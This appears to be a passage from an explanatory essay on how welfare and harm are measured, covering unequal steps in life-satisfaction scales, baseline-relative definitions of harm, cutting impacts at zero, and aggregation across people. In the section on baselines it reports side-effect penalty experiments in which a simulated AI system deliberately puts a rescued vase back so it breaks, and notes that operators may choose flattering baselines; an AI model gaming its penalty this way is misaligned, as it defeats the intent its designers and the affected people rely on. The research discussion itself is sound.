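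If someone's final spacing was nearly equal (C below 0.1), the survey asked whether they had meant it to be exactly equal, and a yes counted as C = 0. The researchers also corrected for people who left sliders close to their random starting points. Among the 883 respondents who passed all checks, the average C was 0.174 (95 percent confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187). About 36 percent said they had meant equal steps, roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and few had a C above 0.5. The averages for the US (0.180) and the UK (0.167) were too close to count as a real difference.

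Other methods gave similar or lower values in most cases:

| Method | Average C |
|---|---|
| Respondents place sliders for each answer | 0.174 |
| Respondents state the size of each gap | 0.124 |
| A random subset is told to treat the steps as equal, and researchers compare their answers with everyone else's | 0.119 |
| Respondents rate their own height, and researchers compare the ratings with centimetres | 0.137 and 0.140 in two surveys |
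| Respondents rate their own weight, and researchers compare the ratings with kilograms | 0.171 and 0.235 in two surveys |

Kaiser and Lepinteur take 0.15 to 0.20 as the plausible range for C and describe the departure from equal steps as mild. Even so, a C of 0.174 could mean that, on a 0–10 scale, each of the five lower steps is about three times as large as each of the five upper ones. Suppose an action raises one person from 2 to 3 and lowers two people from 8 to 7. It does net harm if all steps are equal, but net good if the lower steps are three times as large.

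The estimate could be too high. A careless slider position raises C even for a person who meant equal steps, and because C cannot be negative, no one else's C can fall below zero to offset this. Confidence intervals that all lie above zero are therefore only weak evidence against equal steps. The unequal steps also fell in different places for different people, so they may partly cancel out in the average of a large sample.

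A more basic limit is that the sliders show only how people say they understood the numbers. A respondent can intend equal steps without being able to tell whether two improvements in her life are equally large. The step comparisons that Suppes and Winet proposed would address this, because respondents would compare the improvements directly.

### Rechecking 73 papers

To find out how much unequal steps matter for published research, Kaiser and Lepinteur searched 30 leading economics journals for studies of individual wellbeing published from January 2010 to May 2025. They found 97 that qualified and could rerun 73 of them. The resulting database, WellBase, holds 1,610 regressions and 28,522 coefficients, each an estimate of how some factor such as income or marriage relates to reported wellbeing.

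For every coefficient, they looked for the most equal steps that would reverse its sign. As long as the solution does not require a negative step, the lowest C that brings the coefficient to zero is

C* = |b| / (R × √((K − 2)V))

Here b is the coefficient with equal steps, R is the distance between the top and bottom labels, K is the number of answers, and V is the variance of the factor's effects at the different cuts. A large coefficient is therefore hard to reverse, and a coefficient is easy to reverse if the factor has very different effects at the top and bottom of the scale.

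| Result | Under some relabelling | At plausible C |
|---|---|---|
| The sign of a coefficient reverses | about 60% | about 25% |
| A significant main result loses significance | 24% | 15% |
| A non-significant main result becomes significant | 60% | 30% |

The top row is less alarming than it looks because about 81 percent of the coefficients belong to control variables that the papers did not print, and many of these are so close to zero that their sign was uncertain anyway. Among the main results that were significant at the 5 percent level, almost no sign could be reversed at a plausible C. The choice of formula for C makes little difference, since the share of reversible signs is 28 percent under one alternative and 30 percent under another.

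Borderline results lose statistical significance more easily. About 85 percent of the main results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance at a plausible C, while 95 percent of those with p-values below 0.001 stayed below 0.05 under any relabelling.

Signs were also harder to reverse in natural experiments, such as policy reforms that affected some people and not others. Goff (2022), in *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, gives a reason to trust the signs from such studies. Suppose researchers compare lottery winners with people who played and lost. If winning moves everyone's happiness in the same direction and does not change how people use the scale, the difference in average ratings has the correct sign, even if the steps between ratings are unequal and differ from person to person. If winning makes some people happier and others less happy, the difference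 may have the wrong sign.

### Why sizes are less secure than signs

A decision often depends on how large one effect is compared with another, and relabelling can change this ratio even when it would not reverse the sign of either effect. Suppose a survey has three answers. Losing a job lowers the share of people above the lower cut by 6 percentage points and the share above the upper cut by 2. A long commute lowers these shares by 1 and 3 points. With equal steps, losing a job is twice as bad as a long commute (8 against 4). If the lower step is 1.5 times as large as the upper one, which gives a C of 0.2, losing a job is 2.4 times as bad (11 against 4.5). If the upper step is 1.5 times as large as the lower one, it is 1.6 times as bad (9 against 5.5).

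In this example, the ratio of the two effects would stay between 2/3 and 6 under any relabelling, because those are the ratios at the two cuts. Kaiser and Vendrik derived such bounds for coefficients in general. Kaiser and Lepinteur added the correction that the bounds hold only if no relabelling can reverse the sign of the effect in the denominator. Otherwise the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero, and the ratio is unbounded.

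Nine papers in WellBase estimate the effects of both unemployment and household income. With equal steps between ratings, unemployment lowers reported wellbeing by an average of 0.39 standard deviations, and a 2.7-fold rise in income (one unit of log income) raises it by 0.16. At plausible values of C, the average ratio of the unemployment effect to the income effect ranges from about −2 to −5. If these effects are causal, income would have to be about 7 times as high to make up for unemployment at a ratio of −2, and about 150 times as high at −5. With no limit on C, the average ratio ranges from −1 to −10.

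The instability is smaller in a very large dataset, but it doesn't disappear. Kaiser and Lepinteur ran a standard regression on answers from about 1.2 million Americans. The effects of unemployment and income each kept the same sign at every cut, so no relabelling could reverse either of them. With equal steps, it would take about $226,000 a year to compensate a person on the median income of $54,000 for being unemployed. Allowing a C of up to 0.20 widens this to between $186,000 and $312,000. Goff adds that a regression weights people differently for a yes-or-no variable such as unemployment than for a continuous one such as income, so comparing the sizes of the two effects is less informative even without any relabelling.

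This is a serious limit for WELLBYs, which are meant to compare the sizes of different benefits. If a programme to reduce unemployment produces 10 percent more WELLBYs per pound than an income supplement, their ranking could easily depend on the assumption that the steps between ratings are equal. Plausible unequal steps are unlikely to reverse the ranking if the programme produces ten times as many.

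### Other arguments for averaging

Ratings also predict what people do, so they must contain real information. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite a 2022 study by Kaiser and Andrew Oswald, which found that people's satisfaction with their jobs, housing, health and other parts of life predicts whether they later quit. The relationship is close to a straight line, so a fall from 8 to 7 raises the chance of quitting about as much as a fall from 4 to 3.

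In measurement theory, prediction of this kind does not establish a quantity with equal steps. The straight line relates ratings to actions, and neither has to be proportional to welfare. If the fall from 4 to 3 is a much larger loss of welfare than the fall from 8 to 7, but dissatisfied people react less to each further loss, the line could still be straight. Bond and Lang make a similar point about school test scores, which predict wages and employment although researchers accept that they are only ordinal. A researcher could define the steps by their effect on some outcome, but the steps might then depend on whether that outcome was quitting a job or attempting suicide. Narens and Luce held that equal steps would still need a test that the answers could fail.

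Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, argues that it is rational for respondents to treat the steps on a rating scale as equal. Respondents want the researcher to understand their answers, but the two sides cannot agree in advance on how to use the scale. Two strangers who have to meet in New York without arranging a place face the same problem, and their best option is to choose the most obvious place. For a numerical scale, the obvious choice is equal steps, because people know them from rulers and thermometers. A respondent who used a logarithmic scale could not expect anyone to guess it. By the same reasoning, 0 and 10 should stand for the realistic limits of how people feel.

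Plant accepts that this does not prove what people actually do, so he also reviews evidence. In one study, respondents placed labels from "very bad" to "very good" at roughly equal distances on a line from 1 to 1,000. In another, people reported their mood twice, a week apart, and their answers changed by about the same amount at all levels of happiness. If people were using a logarithmic scale, answers near the top should have changed much less. That inference assumes that the moods of happy and unhappy people vary equally, which is reasonable but hard to check.

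The slider results partly support Plant, since equal steps were the most common intention, but most respondents did not report them. Plant also points out that being unsure whether the steps are equal is no reason to stop treating them as equal unless we know in which direction that is wrong. This is a good argument for using equal steps as a best guess, but a close decision might still come out differently with other plausible steps.

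Response times could help show how happiness varies among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur describe a method by Liu and Netzer (2023) based on people's tendency to choose faster when they are far from the threshold between two answers. Someone who says "very happy" at once is probably further above the threshold than someone who hesitates. This inference holds provided that hesitation comes from closeness to the threshold and not from tiredness or slow reading.

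Another response is to compare medians instead of means. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (Oparina and Srisuma, 2019) attributes this suggestion to Chen and colleagues. Relabelling the scale never changes the order of the medians. The mean and median of a bell curve are equal, so researchers can keep many existing estimates and reinterpret them as estimates of medians. In the example with groups P and Q, the medians are 0.50 and 0.60, and stretching the low end never puts P's median ahead.

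This answers Bond and Lang about which group ranks higher, but it still depends on assuming that happiness follows a bell curve. The middle person in each group said "pretty happy", so only the fitted curves place one above the other. Medians also cannot replace means in a calculation of total benefit, because they don't reflect the size of gains and losses away from the middle.

### Ratings of harm

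The mathematics applies to any ordered scale, so a developer can use it for severity ratings by people or language models. Suppose a model rates the worst harm in each of a chatbot's conversations from 1 to 5. If a new version of the chatbot has a smaller share of conversations above each level from 1 to 4, its average severity is lower under any relabelling. If it has fewer minor harms but more catastrophic ones, which version has the lower average depends on the distances assigned between levels. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that results outside wellbeing research are also vulnerable to relabelling when they reran 16 papers on subjects such as trust, attitudes to risk and political preferences. Depending on the subject, 44 to 58 percent of the estimates had a sign that some relabelling could reverse, compared with 41 percent for wellbeing papers in the same five journals.

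The distinction between signs and sizes matters even more for harm, because when an action helps some people and hurts others, the sign of its net effect depends on the relative sizes of the gains and losses. That sign is therefore as sensitive to the sizes of the steps between ratings as the ratio between the effects of unemployment and income is.

The value of 0.174 does not carry over. It comes from American and British adults who rated their own life satisfaction on eleven numbered answers, and there are several reasons to expect a different value for harm:

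- Severity scales often use words such as Minor and Major, which do not suggest equal steps in the way that numbers do.
- They tend to have few levels. Kaiser and Vendrik note that departures from equal steps seem to be larger on scales with as few as three answers.
- Harms range from a scratch to many deaths. A judge who has to fit them into five levels may sensibly make each level many times worse than the one below, so Plant's reasoning could favour steps that grow.
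- The top level has no natural limit, so "Catastrophic" can cover one death or a million.

Averaging many ratings also does less to correct for uneven spacing when they all come from one model. If a thousand people each space the levels in their own way, some of the differences cancel out. A single language model may use the same uneven steps every time, so more ratings would make the average more precise but leave it distorted. Response times also help little, because a typical language model does about the same amount of computation for a one-word answer whether the choice is close or easy.

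A developer could give the slider task to a language model and then test other labels whose C is no higher than the model's. But the model might space the sliders equally because numbers usually work that way, even if it does not use equal steps when rating actual cases. Having the model compare the steps between described injuries would be more informative.

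## Measuring harm from a baseline and cutting it off at zero

Suppose a judge has compared enough steps between outcomes to put one patient's welfare levels on an interval scale. The scores are 40 with no treatment, 55 with drug A and 70 with drug B. Drug B does the patient twice as much good as drug A, because it raises the score by 30 points rather than 15, and this ratio is the same on every other admissible scale. We can't conclude that drug B leaves the patient 1.75 times as well off as no treatment, because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

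### Why impact has a real zero

An interval scale allows us to replace every welfare level w with aw + b. The impact of an action on one being then becomes

[a × w(action) + b] − [a × w(baseline) + b] = a × [w(action) − w(baseline)]

The constant b cancels out and only the unit a remains, so impact lies on a ratio scale. Impact is zero when the action leaves the being exactly as well off as the baseline would. Similarly, a temperature rise of zero is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit, even though 0°C is 32°F.

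Finding this zero doesn't require knowing the welfare level at which being alive stops being good for someone. However, the welfare levels for the outcome and the baseline must be on the same scale. If one model scores the outcome and another scores the baseline, each may have its own constant b. If these constants differ, they don't cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so an action that changes nothing can appear to help or harm.

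### What remains on an ordinal scale

Suppose the levels are only ordinal and an action is certain to move a person from 3 to 4. Its impact is positive under every relabelling that preserves order, but the size of that impact could be any positive number. We therefore can't tell whether a rise from 3 to 4 is larger than a fall from 3 to 2.

For this reason, even the sign of an impact can be lost when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the baseline leaves a person at 3 for certain, and an action leaves her at 2 or 5 with equal chance. The expected impact is

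½ × (2 − 3) + ½ × (5 − 3) = +0.5

Now relabel the steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 0, 2, 6, 7, 8, which keeps their order. The expected impact becomes

½ × (2 − 6) + ½ × (8 − 6) = −1

The action is better than the baseline on average only if the rise from 3 to 5 is larger than the fall from 3 to 2, and the order of the steps doesn't determine which is larger. The test at every cut of the scale, which Kaiser and Vendrik applied to happiness surveys, also works here. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (Mandel and Rodan, 2026) derives the same formula for treatment effects. In the example, the action lowers the chance of ending above 2 from 100 to 50 percent and raises the chance of ending above 3 from 0 to 50 percent. These effects have opposite signs, so the result depends on the sizes of the steps.

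*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a medical example with invented numbers. The six possible outcomes for a patient with latent tuberculosis are, from worst to best, death, tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them. Without treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest still have latent tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics. Weak antibiotics cure one sixth, without side effects, and leave the rest with tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics. The table shows the average score of each option under three sets of labels.

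| Labels, from worst to best outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.17 | 6 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.67 | 5 | 5.83 |

With no treatment as the baseline, strong antibiotics have an expected impact of +1.83 under the second set of labels and −1.67 under the third. Sawant and Stensrud add that suitable labels can produce any ranking of the three options.

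The harm rate, the share of people whom an action leaves worse off, avoids this problem because it uses only the order of each person's two outcomes. It is also ethically attractive because, as *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) points out, a large benefit to one group of patients can't hide small harms to most of the others, as it can in an average.

However, nobody observes both of a patient's possible outcomes, so the data rarely determine the harm rate. Lu, Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *Treatment effects on ordinal outcomes*, calculate the range of rates that fit the data. In the tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics could leave between a third and a half of patients worse off than no treatment would. Statisticians have tried to narrow such ranges by assuming that patients who would do well untreated also tend to do well with treatment. Mandel and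 Rodan found that this assumption isn't enough to justify the narrower ranges. In one of their examples, 14 percent of patients benefit, which is below the supposed minimum of 15.6 percent.

Estimating the harm rate can also require a stronger scale than the harm rate itself does. Li and colleagues calculate it from the difference between two average outcomes, divided by the spread of the individual differences. This ratio stays the same when the unit or zero point changes, but not when a relabelling stretches one end of the scale.

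Because the harm rate does not reflect the size of harms, comparing treatments two at a time can also rank them in a circle. In the tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics harm at most half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics harm at most half compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics harm between two thirds and five sixths of patients compared with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that this kind of harm is an inadequate basis for decisions and prefer to compare average utilities. The circle arises because the baseline changes between comparisons. If no treatment is always the baseline, each drug has a single harm rate and a circle is impossible, but the harm rate still counts a death and a mild side effect equally.

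### Harm as a loss compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed a definition of harm that also counts its size. Like the harm value in the surgery case, it is the average loss with gains counted as zero, measured here against a default action:

expected harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(action))]

Expected benefit is defined like expected harm, but with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. For the person with a sure 3, the action has an expected benefit of ½ × 2 = 1 and an expected harm of ½ × 1 = 0.5, so the expected impact is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5.

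A system that maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more point of expected harm for one more point of expected benefit. To give harm extra weight, Richens and colleagues have the system maximise

expected utility − λ × expected harm

where λ is its degree of harm aversion. Each point of harm then has to bring at least 1 + λ points of benefit. If we replace every utility U with aU + b, expected harm becomes a times as large, and the whole expression becomes a times its old value plus b. The ranking of the actions doesn't change, so λ is a pure number without a unit, unlike the penalty β in the surgery case.

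In one example, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment. It can multiply her stake by up to 20, add a certain $10 to her return, or cancel the investment. If it maximises her return minus λ times the expected harm, it switches from the twentyfold stake to the certain $10 when λ passes about 11.9, whether it calculates in dollars or cents. A more traditional assistant subtracts λ times the variance of the return instead. It never chooses the certain $10, and it cancels the investment once λ reaches about 0.0031. In cents, that threshold would be about 0.000031, because switching from dollars to cents multiplies the return by 100 but its variance by 10,000.

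Richens and colleagues also applied their rule to a model of aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A smaller dose could cut the expected harm by 90 percent and the treatment effect by only 2 percent. Changing the zero or the unit of the symptom score would not affect these percentages, because they compare differences in the score. But the model sets utility equal to the fall in the score, so the percentages would be different if the first few points of improvement mattered more to patients than later ones.

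### Harm as a shortfall from a default level

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use a default level of utility in place of a default action:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

- u(o) is the person's utility in the actual outcome o.
- u(o′) is her utility in o′, the outcome under an alternative action.
- d is the default utility, the level she can reasonably expect.
- min(d, u(o′)) is the lower of those two levels. Falling short of it counts as harm, but missing out on more than the default doesn't, and neither does missing out on something no alternative could have given her.
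- max(0, …) prevents harm from being negative.

The formula applies only if the chosen action, rather than the alternative, caused o rather than o′. If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest value the formula gives for any of them.

In one example, a waiter's utility is his tip in dollars divided by 100, and a customary tip of $20 sets the baseline d at 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and tips $1, the harm is min(0.2, 0.05) − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30 and tips $1, the harm is min(0.2, 0.3) − 0.01 = 0.19. If she has $30 and tips $20, she does no harm, although she could have given more.

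This definition is meaningful on an interval scale only if d is rescaled along with the utilities. Suppose a programmer rescales the utilities from 0–1 to 0–100 but leaves d at 0.2. When Alice has $30 and tips $1, the formula now gives max(0, min(0.2, 30) − 1) = 0, or no harm. With d rescaled to 20, it gives 19, which is the old value of 0.19 in the new unit. It is therefore safer to specify the default as an outcome, such as "a $20 tip", and have the system look up its utility.

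Moving one bracket in the formula makes its result depend on where zero is set on the utility scale. Richens and colleagues restate the formula as max(0, min(d, u(o′) − u(o))), and one step of a proof in *Quantifying Harm* has the same form. This version compares d, a level of utility, with a difference between two levels. For the same $1 tip, it gives min(0.2, 0.29) = 0.2. If we add 1 to every utility and to d, it gives min(1.2, 0.29) = 0.29, although nothing about the waiter has changed. The original formula gives 0.19 in both cases.

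Beckers and colleagues also allow the default to be an interval from d_h to d_b. Utilities below d_h can be harms, utilities above d_b can be benefits, and utilities in between are neither. If guests at a child's birthday usually bring a gift worth $15 to $20, a $10 gift harms the child and a $25 gift benefits her.

When the baseline is an interval, benefit minus harm need not equal the difference in expected utility. Suppose the interval runs from $15 to $20, and a guest can bring either a $15 gift or a mystery box that is equally likely to be worth $13 or $21. The child's utility is proportional to the price. The box is worth $2 more than the gift on average, but its expected harm is ½ × (15 − 13) = 1 and its expected benefit is ½ × (21 − 20) = 0.5, because gains inside the interval don't count. The result is meaningful as long as both ends of the interval are rescaled with the utilities,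 but anyone who uses an interval has to defend ignoring those gains.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Both research groups discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Eighty percent of patients survive with either treatment, but Richens and colleagues observe that doctors favour treatment 1.

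| Share of patients harmed | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. Treatment 2 kills 20 percent of patients, half of whom would have recovered on their own.

Beckers and colleagues take a cure as the default and consider every alternative. Of the 20 percent of patients who die after treatment 1, four fifths (16 percent of all patients) would have survived with treatment 2. Treatment 2 causes the death of every patient who dies from it, even those the disease would have killed anyway.

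The two groups disagree about which alternatives count and what it takes to cause a death. Better measurement of welfare could not settle this, because there are only two outcomes, life and death, and so no question of whether the steps between outcomes are equal.

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so leaving patients untreated would be preferable to treatment 2. This is a good argument against minimising harm alone. The rule that Richens and colleagues propose also counts expected utility. It gives treatment 2 a value of 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment a value of 0.5, so it favours no treatment only if λ is above 3. The objection still partly applies to this rule, since λ was as high as 100 in the aripiprazole example.

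Richens and colleagues reply that it is odd to call treatment 1 harmful when it never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment. Drug trials usually measure harm against a placebo, and a drug that works less well than another is normally called less beneficial.

### Choosing the baseline

If a system simply maximises the total impact on a fixed set of beings, the baseline doesn't affect its choice. The system subtracts the same baseline levels for every action, so changing the baseline shifts all the totals by the same amount. The baseline matters once the system cuts impacts off at zero or gives harms extra weight.

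Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who can take medication that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that either cures her (1) or kills her (0). Suppose the risk of death is 10 percent. If the default is full health, medication has an expected harm of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because surgery would probably have cured her, and surgery has an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the default is the stable condition she is used to, medication does no harm and the expected harm of surgery is still 0.05. The least harmful option changes from surgery to medication, although the utilities are the same. Under the rule with λ and with medication as the default action, surgery would still rank higher unless λ were above 8.

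The baseline can also change the sign of an impact that is certain. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car within 8 seconds unless it changes course. Its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and he is injured. If the utilities are 0 for hitting the car, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 1 for no injury, the impact is +0.5 compared with doing nothing. Bob claims he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he is right, the impact is −0.5 compared with alerting him.

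Doing nothing is not always a suitable baseline. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, most people would say she has failed to benefit him, not harmed him. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, withholding them harms him. Richens and colleagues use this example to argue that the right baseline depends on what the agent owes the other person.

A badly chosen baseline can also give an AI system bad incentives. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied systems that receive a reward for a task minus β times a measure of how far they have moved the world from a baseline. They found different problems with different baselines:

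- With the starting state as the baseline, a system in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would have changed the world irreversibly.
- With a world in which the system had never acted as the baseline, a system earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off a belt. It then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have done without the system.
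- With a baseline in which the system skips only its latest action, the penalty for saving the vase applies once, so there is no reason to put it back. The designers then have to project both futures forward, or the penalty misses delayed effects.

These penalties measure changes to the world, and a change can be good or bad for people.

A system's operator may also be tempted to pick a flattering baseline. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to charge for the risks of an agent's actions. Under this scheme, a contract fixes the baseline, a "do nothing" option, for each action in advance, so the operator can't replace it after seeing the charge. Another possible baseline, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes to Kosoy, is the expected performance of an agent that leaves every decision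 to a human.

### Cutting before or after adding

Suppose an action has an impact of −2 on one person and +3 on another. If we add the impacts first and then cut off at zero, the total is +1 and the harm is max(0, −1) = 0. If we cut off each person's harm at zero before adding, the harms are 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Both results are meaningful as long as one point means the same amount of welfare for both people. Changing the unit multiplies both results by the same factor, and changing the zero of the welfare levels affects neither, so the choice of which step to do first is an ethical one.

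Cutting each person's harm off at zero before adding across people keeps one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. Beckers and colleagues give the case of a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health. If we add first, killing Billy gives a net gain of 4 and therefore no harm. If we cut first, killing him gives a harm of 1, and leaving him alone harms nobody.

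The same question arises when the two numbers are possible outcomes for one person. Richens and colleagues apply the cutoff at zero before averaging, so treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 lives per patient. If they had averaged first, its harm would be zero, because it raises survival from 50 to 80 percent. The definition was meant to distinguish the two treatments, and it could not do so if the averaging came first.

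Cutting off each effect at zero before adding them up is less convincing when one person experiences several effects in the same outcome. A vaccination that causes a day of pain and prevents a month of illness leaves the patient better off, and few people would want to count the pain as harm that the protection can't offset. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the effects. A single effect of −2 gives a harm of 2, but if a model lists it as −5 and +3, the harm is 5. For harm to people, it is therefore usually better to add up all the effects on a person within each outcome, then cut off the total at zero, and only then combine the results across outcomes and people.

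Krakovna and colleagues face a similar choice in measuring side effects. They measure how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach, set the difference to zero for states that have become easier to reach, and then average the results, so new options don't make up for lost ones. A related measure uses the absolute size of each difference, so it penalises improvements as well as losses.

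### Errors close to zero

Cutting at zero also turns random errors into apparent harm. Suppose an action has no effect on 1,000 people, but the estimates of its impact on each of them have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. Before the cut, the errors roughly cancel out. After the cut, only the errors in one direction remain, and the average harm is

5/√(2π) ≈ 2 points per person

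This adds up to about 2,000 points of harm that nobody suffered. The harm rate is even less accurate, because about half the people count as harmed no matter how small the errors are.

Richens and colleagues derive the same expression for real differences between people. If a treatment has no effect on average but individual effects follow a bell curve, the expected harm is the standard deviation of those effects divided by √(2π). So we can't tell from the estimates alone whether an average harm of 2 points comes from patients who respond differently or from a judge who scores inconsistently.

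Scoring the baseline twice, and treating the second set of scores as if they came from an action, can show how much apparent harm comes from error alone. Subtracting this amount from everyone's harm would be too simple, because the distortion is concentrated near the no-change point. For a person with a true impact of +10, errors of the same size produce an average apparent harm of only 0.04 points.

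A better approach is to have the judge score each person's outcomes several times and average the scores before cutting them off at zero. With four independent estimates, the standard deviation falls from 5 to 2.5 and the false harm from 2 points to 1. Averaging over different people before the cut would also reduce the noise, but it would let gains cancel real losses. Another option is a default interval. If only the part of a loss beyond 10 points counts, the false harm falls to 0.04 points, but a real loss of 8 points is ignored.

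### Cutting at the middle of a rating scale

Measuring harm from the midpoint of a rating scale, which often looks like a natural cutoff, ignores whether the system made a person better or worse off. Suppose a developer has a model rate how well off people are on a scale from 0 to 10 and counts every point below 5 as harm. The developer would then record a harm of 1 when the system raises someone from 2 to 4, and no harm when it lowers someone from 9 to 6. Similarly, Richens and colleagues point out that a thief who steals half of a lottery winner's jackpot harms her even though she is still rich.

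Adding up shortfalls below 5 can be a reasonable way to measure how badly off people are, if 5 has a fixed meaning such as "able to meet basic needs". But the total measures welfare levels, not impact. Like the default d, the cut-off also has to change whenever the ratings are relabelled.

Scales from −5 to +5 carry a similar risk. Even if the instructions define zero as "no better or worse off than if the system had done nothing", a model may use it to mean "acceptable" or "normal". A developer can check this by having the model rate doing nothing. Suppose it rates doing nothing −1 and a proposed answer −0.5. Cutting off at zero would count the answer as harmful, although the model rates it as better than doing nothing. If the steps on the scale are equal, subtracting the rating for doing nothing from every rating restores the intended zero and gives the answer an impact of +0.5.

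## Adding and averaging across people and other affected beings

An interval scale for each person is enough to tell who gains and who loses from an action, but not whether the gains outweigh the losses. Suppose an action has an impact of −2 on Ann and +3 on Ben. The impacts add up to +1, so the action seems to do more good than harm. But if Ann's welfare lies on an interval scale, doubling all her numbers is an admissible transformation. Her impact becomes −4 and the total becomes −1, although the action's effects on them are the same.

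Other ways of combining the two results depend on other comparisons between Ann and Ben. Suppose Ann is at 6 without the action and 4 with it, and Ben at 2 without it and 5 with it. Each cell of the table gives the result without the action, then the result with it.

| Relabelling | Sum of levels | Lowest level | Product of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 → 9 | 2 → 4 | 12 → 20 |
| Double Ann's numbers | 14 → 13 | 2 → 5 | 24 → 40 |
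| Add 10 to Ben's numbers | 18 → 19 | 6 → 4 | 72 → 60 |
| Change 6 to 11 for both people | 13 → 9 | 2 → 4 | 22 → 20 |

Moving Ben's zero doesn't affect which sum is larger, but it reverses the comparison of the lowest levels because Ben is no longer the worse off. Stretching the top of a shared scale changes which sum is larger but not the order of the lowest levels.

### Which rules each kind of comparison permits

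In the 1970s economists turned this kind of check into a general method. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) traces it to Amartya Sen, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, and Kevin Roberts. Economists using the method first assume which comparisons between people are possible. They then require a rule for ranking actions to give the same ranking under every relabelling of the numbers that preserves those comparisons.

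| What we can compare between people | Relabellings that preserve it | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a separate unit and zero for each person | one person's interests decide |
| Levels | one increasing relabelling for everyone | maximin, which ranks actions by the level of the worst-off person |
| Units | one unit for everyone, a separate zero for each person | the sum of impacts |
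| Levels and units | one unit and one zero for everyone | sums, maximin and mixtures of the two |
| Nothing, but each person has a real zero and a positive level | a separate unit for each person | the product of levels |

The top row follows from a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) explains that Arrow wanted a rule that works for all possible individual rankings, prefers whatever is better for everyone, and compares two options only by how people fare in those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only such rules are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always prevails.

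Arrow's rule used only the order of each person's outcomes, but giving everyone a separate interval scale doesn't help. When we compare two options, each person has just two numbers. Changing the unit and zero of a person's scale can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order, so Ann's 6 and 4 could just as well be 100 and 1. Because Ann's scale isn't linked to Ben's, the size of the gap between each person's two numbers can't affect the result.

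d’Aspremont and Gevers (1976), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, compared sets of axioms that differ mainly in the information about welfare that a planner has. If only levels are comparable, a rule has to give absolute priority either to the worst-off person whom the choice affects or to the best-off one. This result also assumes that the rule treats everyone alike, counts any gain that costs nobody anything as an improvement, and ignores people who fare the same either way.

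Unit comparability is possible without level comparability. In experiments that Nebel describes, people match a difference in loudness between two sounds with a difference in brightness between two lights, without having to say whether a sound is louder than a light is bright. Similarly, it seems to make sense to say that one person's desire to keep her job is stronger than another's preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla, even if we can't say which of them is better off.

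When units are comparable but each person's zero can be set separately, a rule that treats everyone alike ranks outcomes by their sum. For example, the levels (6, 2) and (4, 4) for Ann and Ben have the same total. Subtracting 4 from Ann's numbers and 2 from Ben's only moves their zeros, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The results, (2, 0) and (0, 2), differ only in who has which number, so the rule has to rank them equally, and therefore (6, 2) and (4, 4) as well. The action leads to (4, 5), which is better than (4, 4) for Ben and no worse for Ann, so the rule favours the action.

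Nebel objects to the step that swaps the numbers. If we can't compare levels, Ann's 2 and Ben's 2 needn't stand for the same level of welfare, so (2, 0) and (0, 2) aren't the same situation with the people exchanged. The argument works if we assume that gains and losses of equal size count equally whoever has them, but Nebel points out that this is almost the conclusion the argument was supposed to establish. So unit comparability makes the sum of impacts meaningful but gives little independent reason to maximise it.

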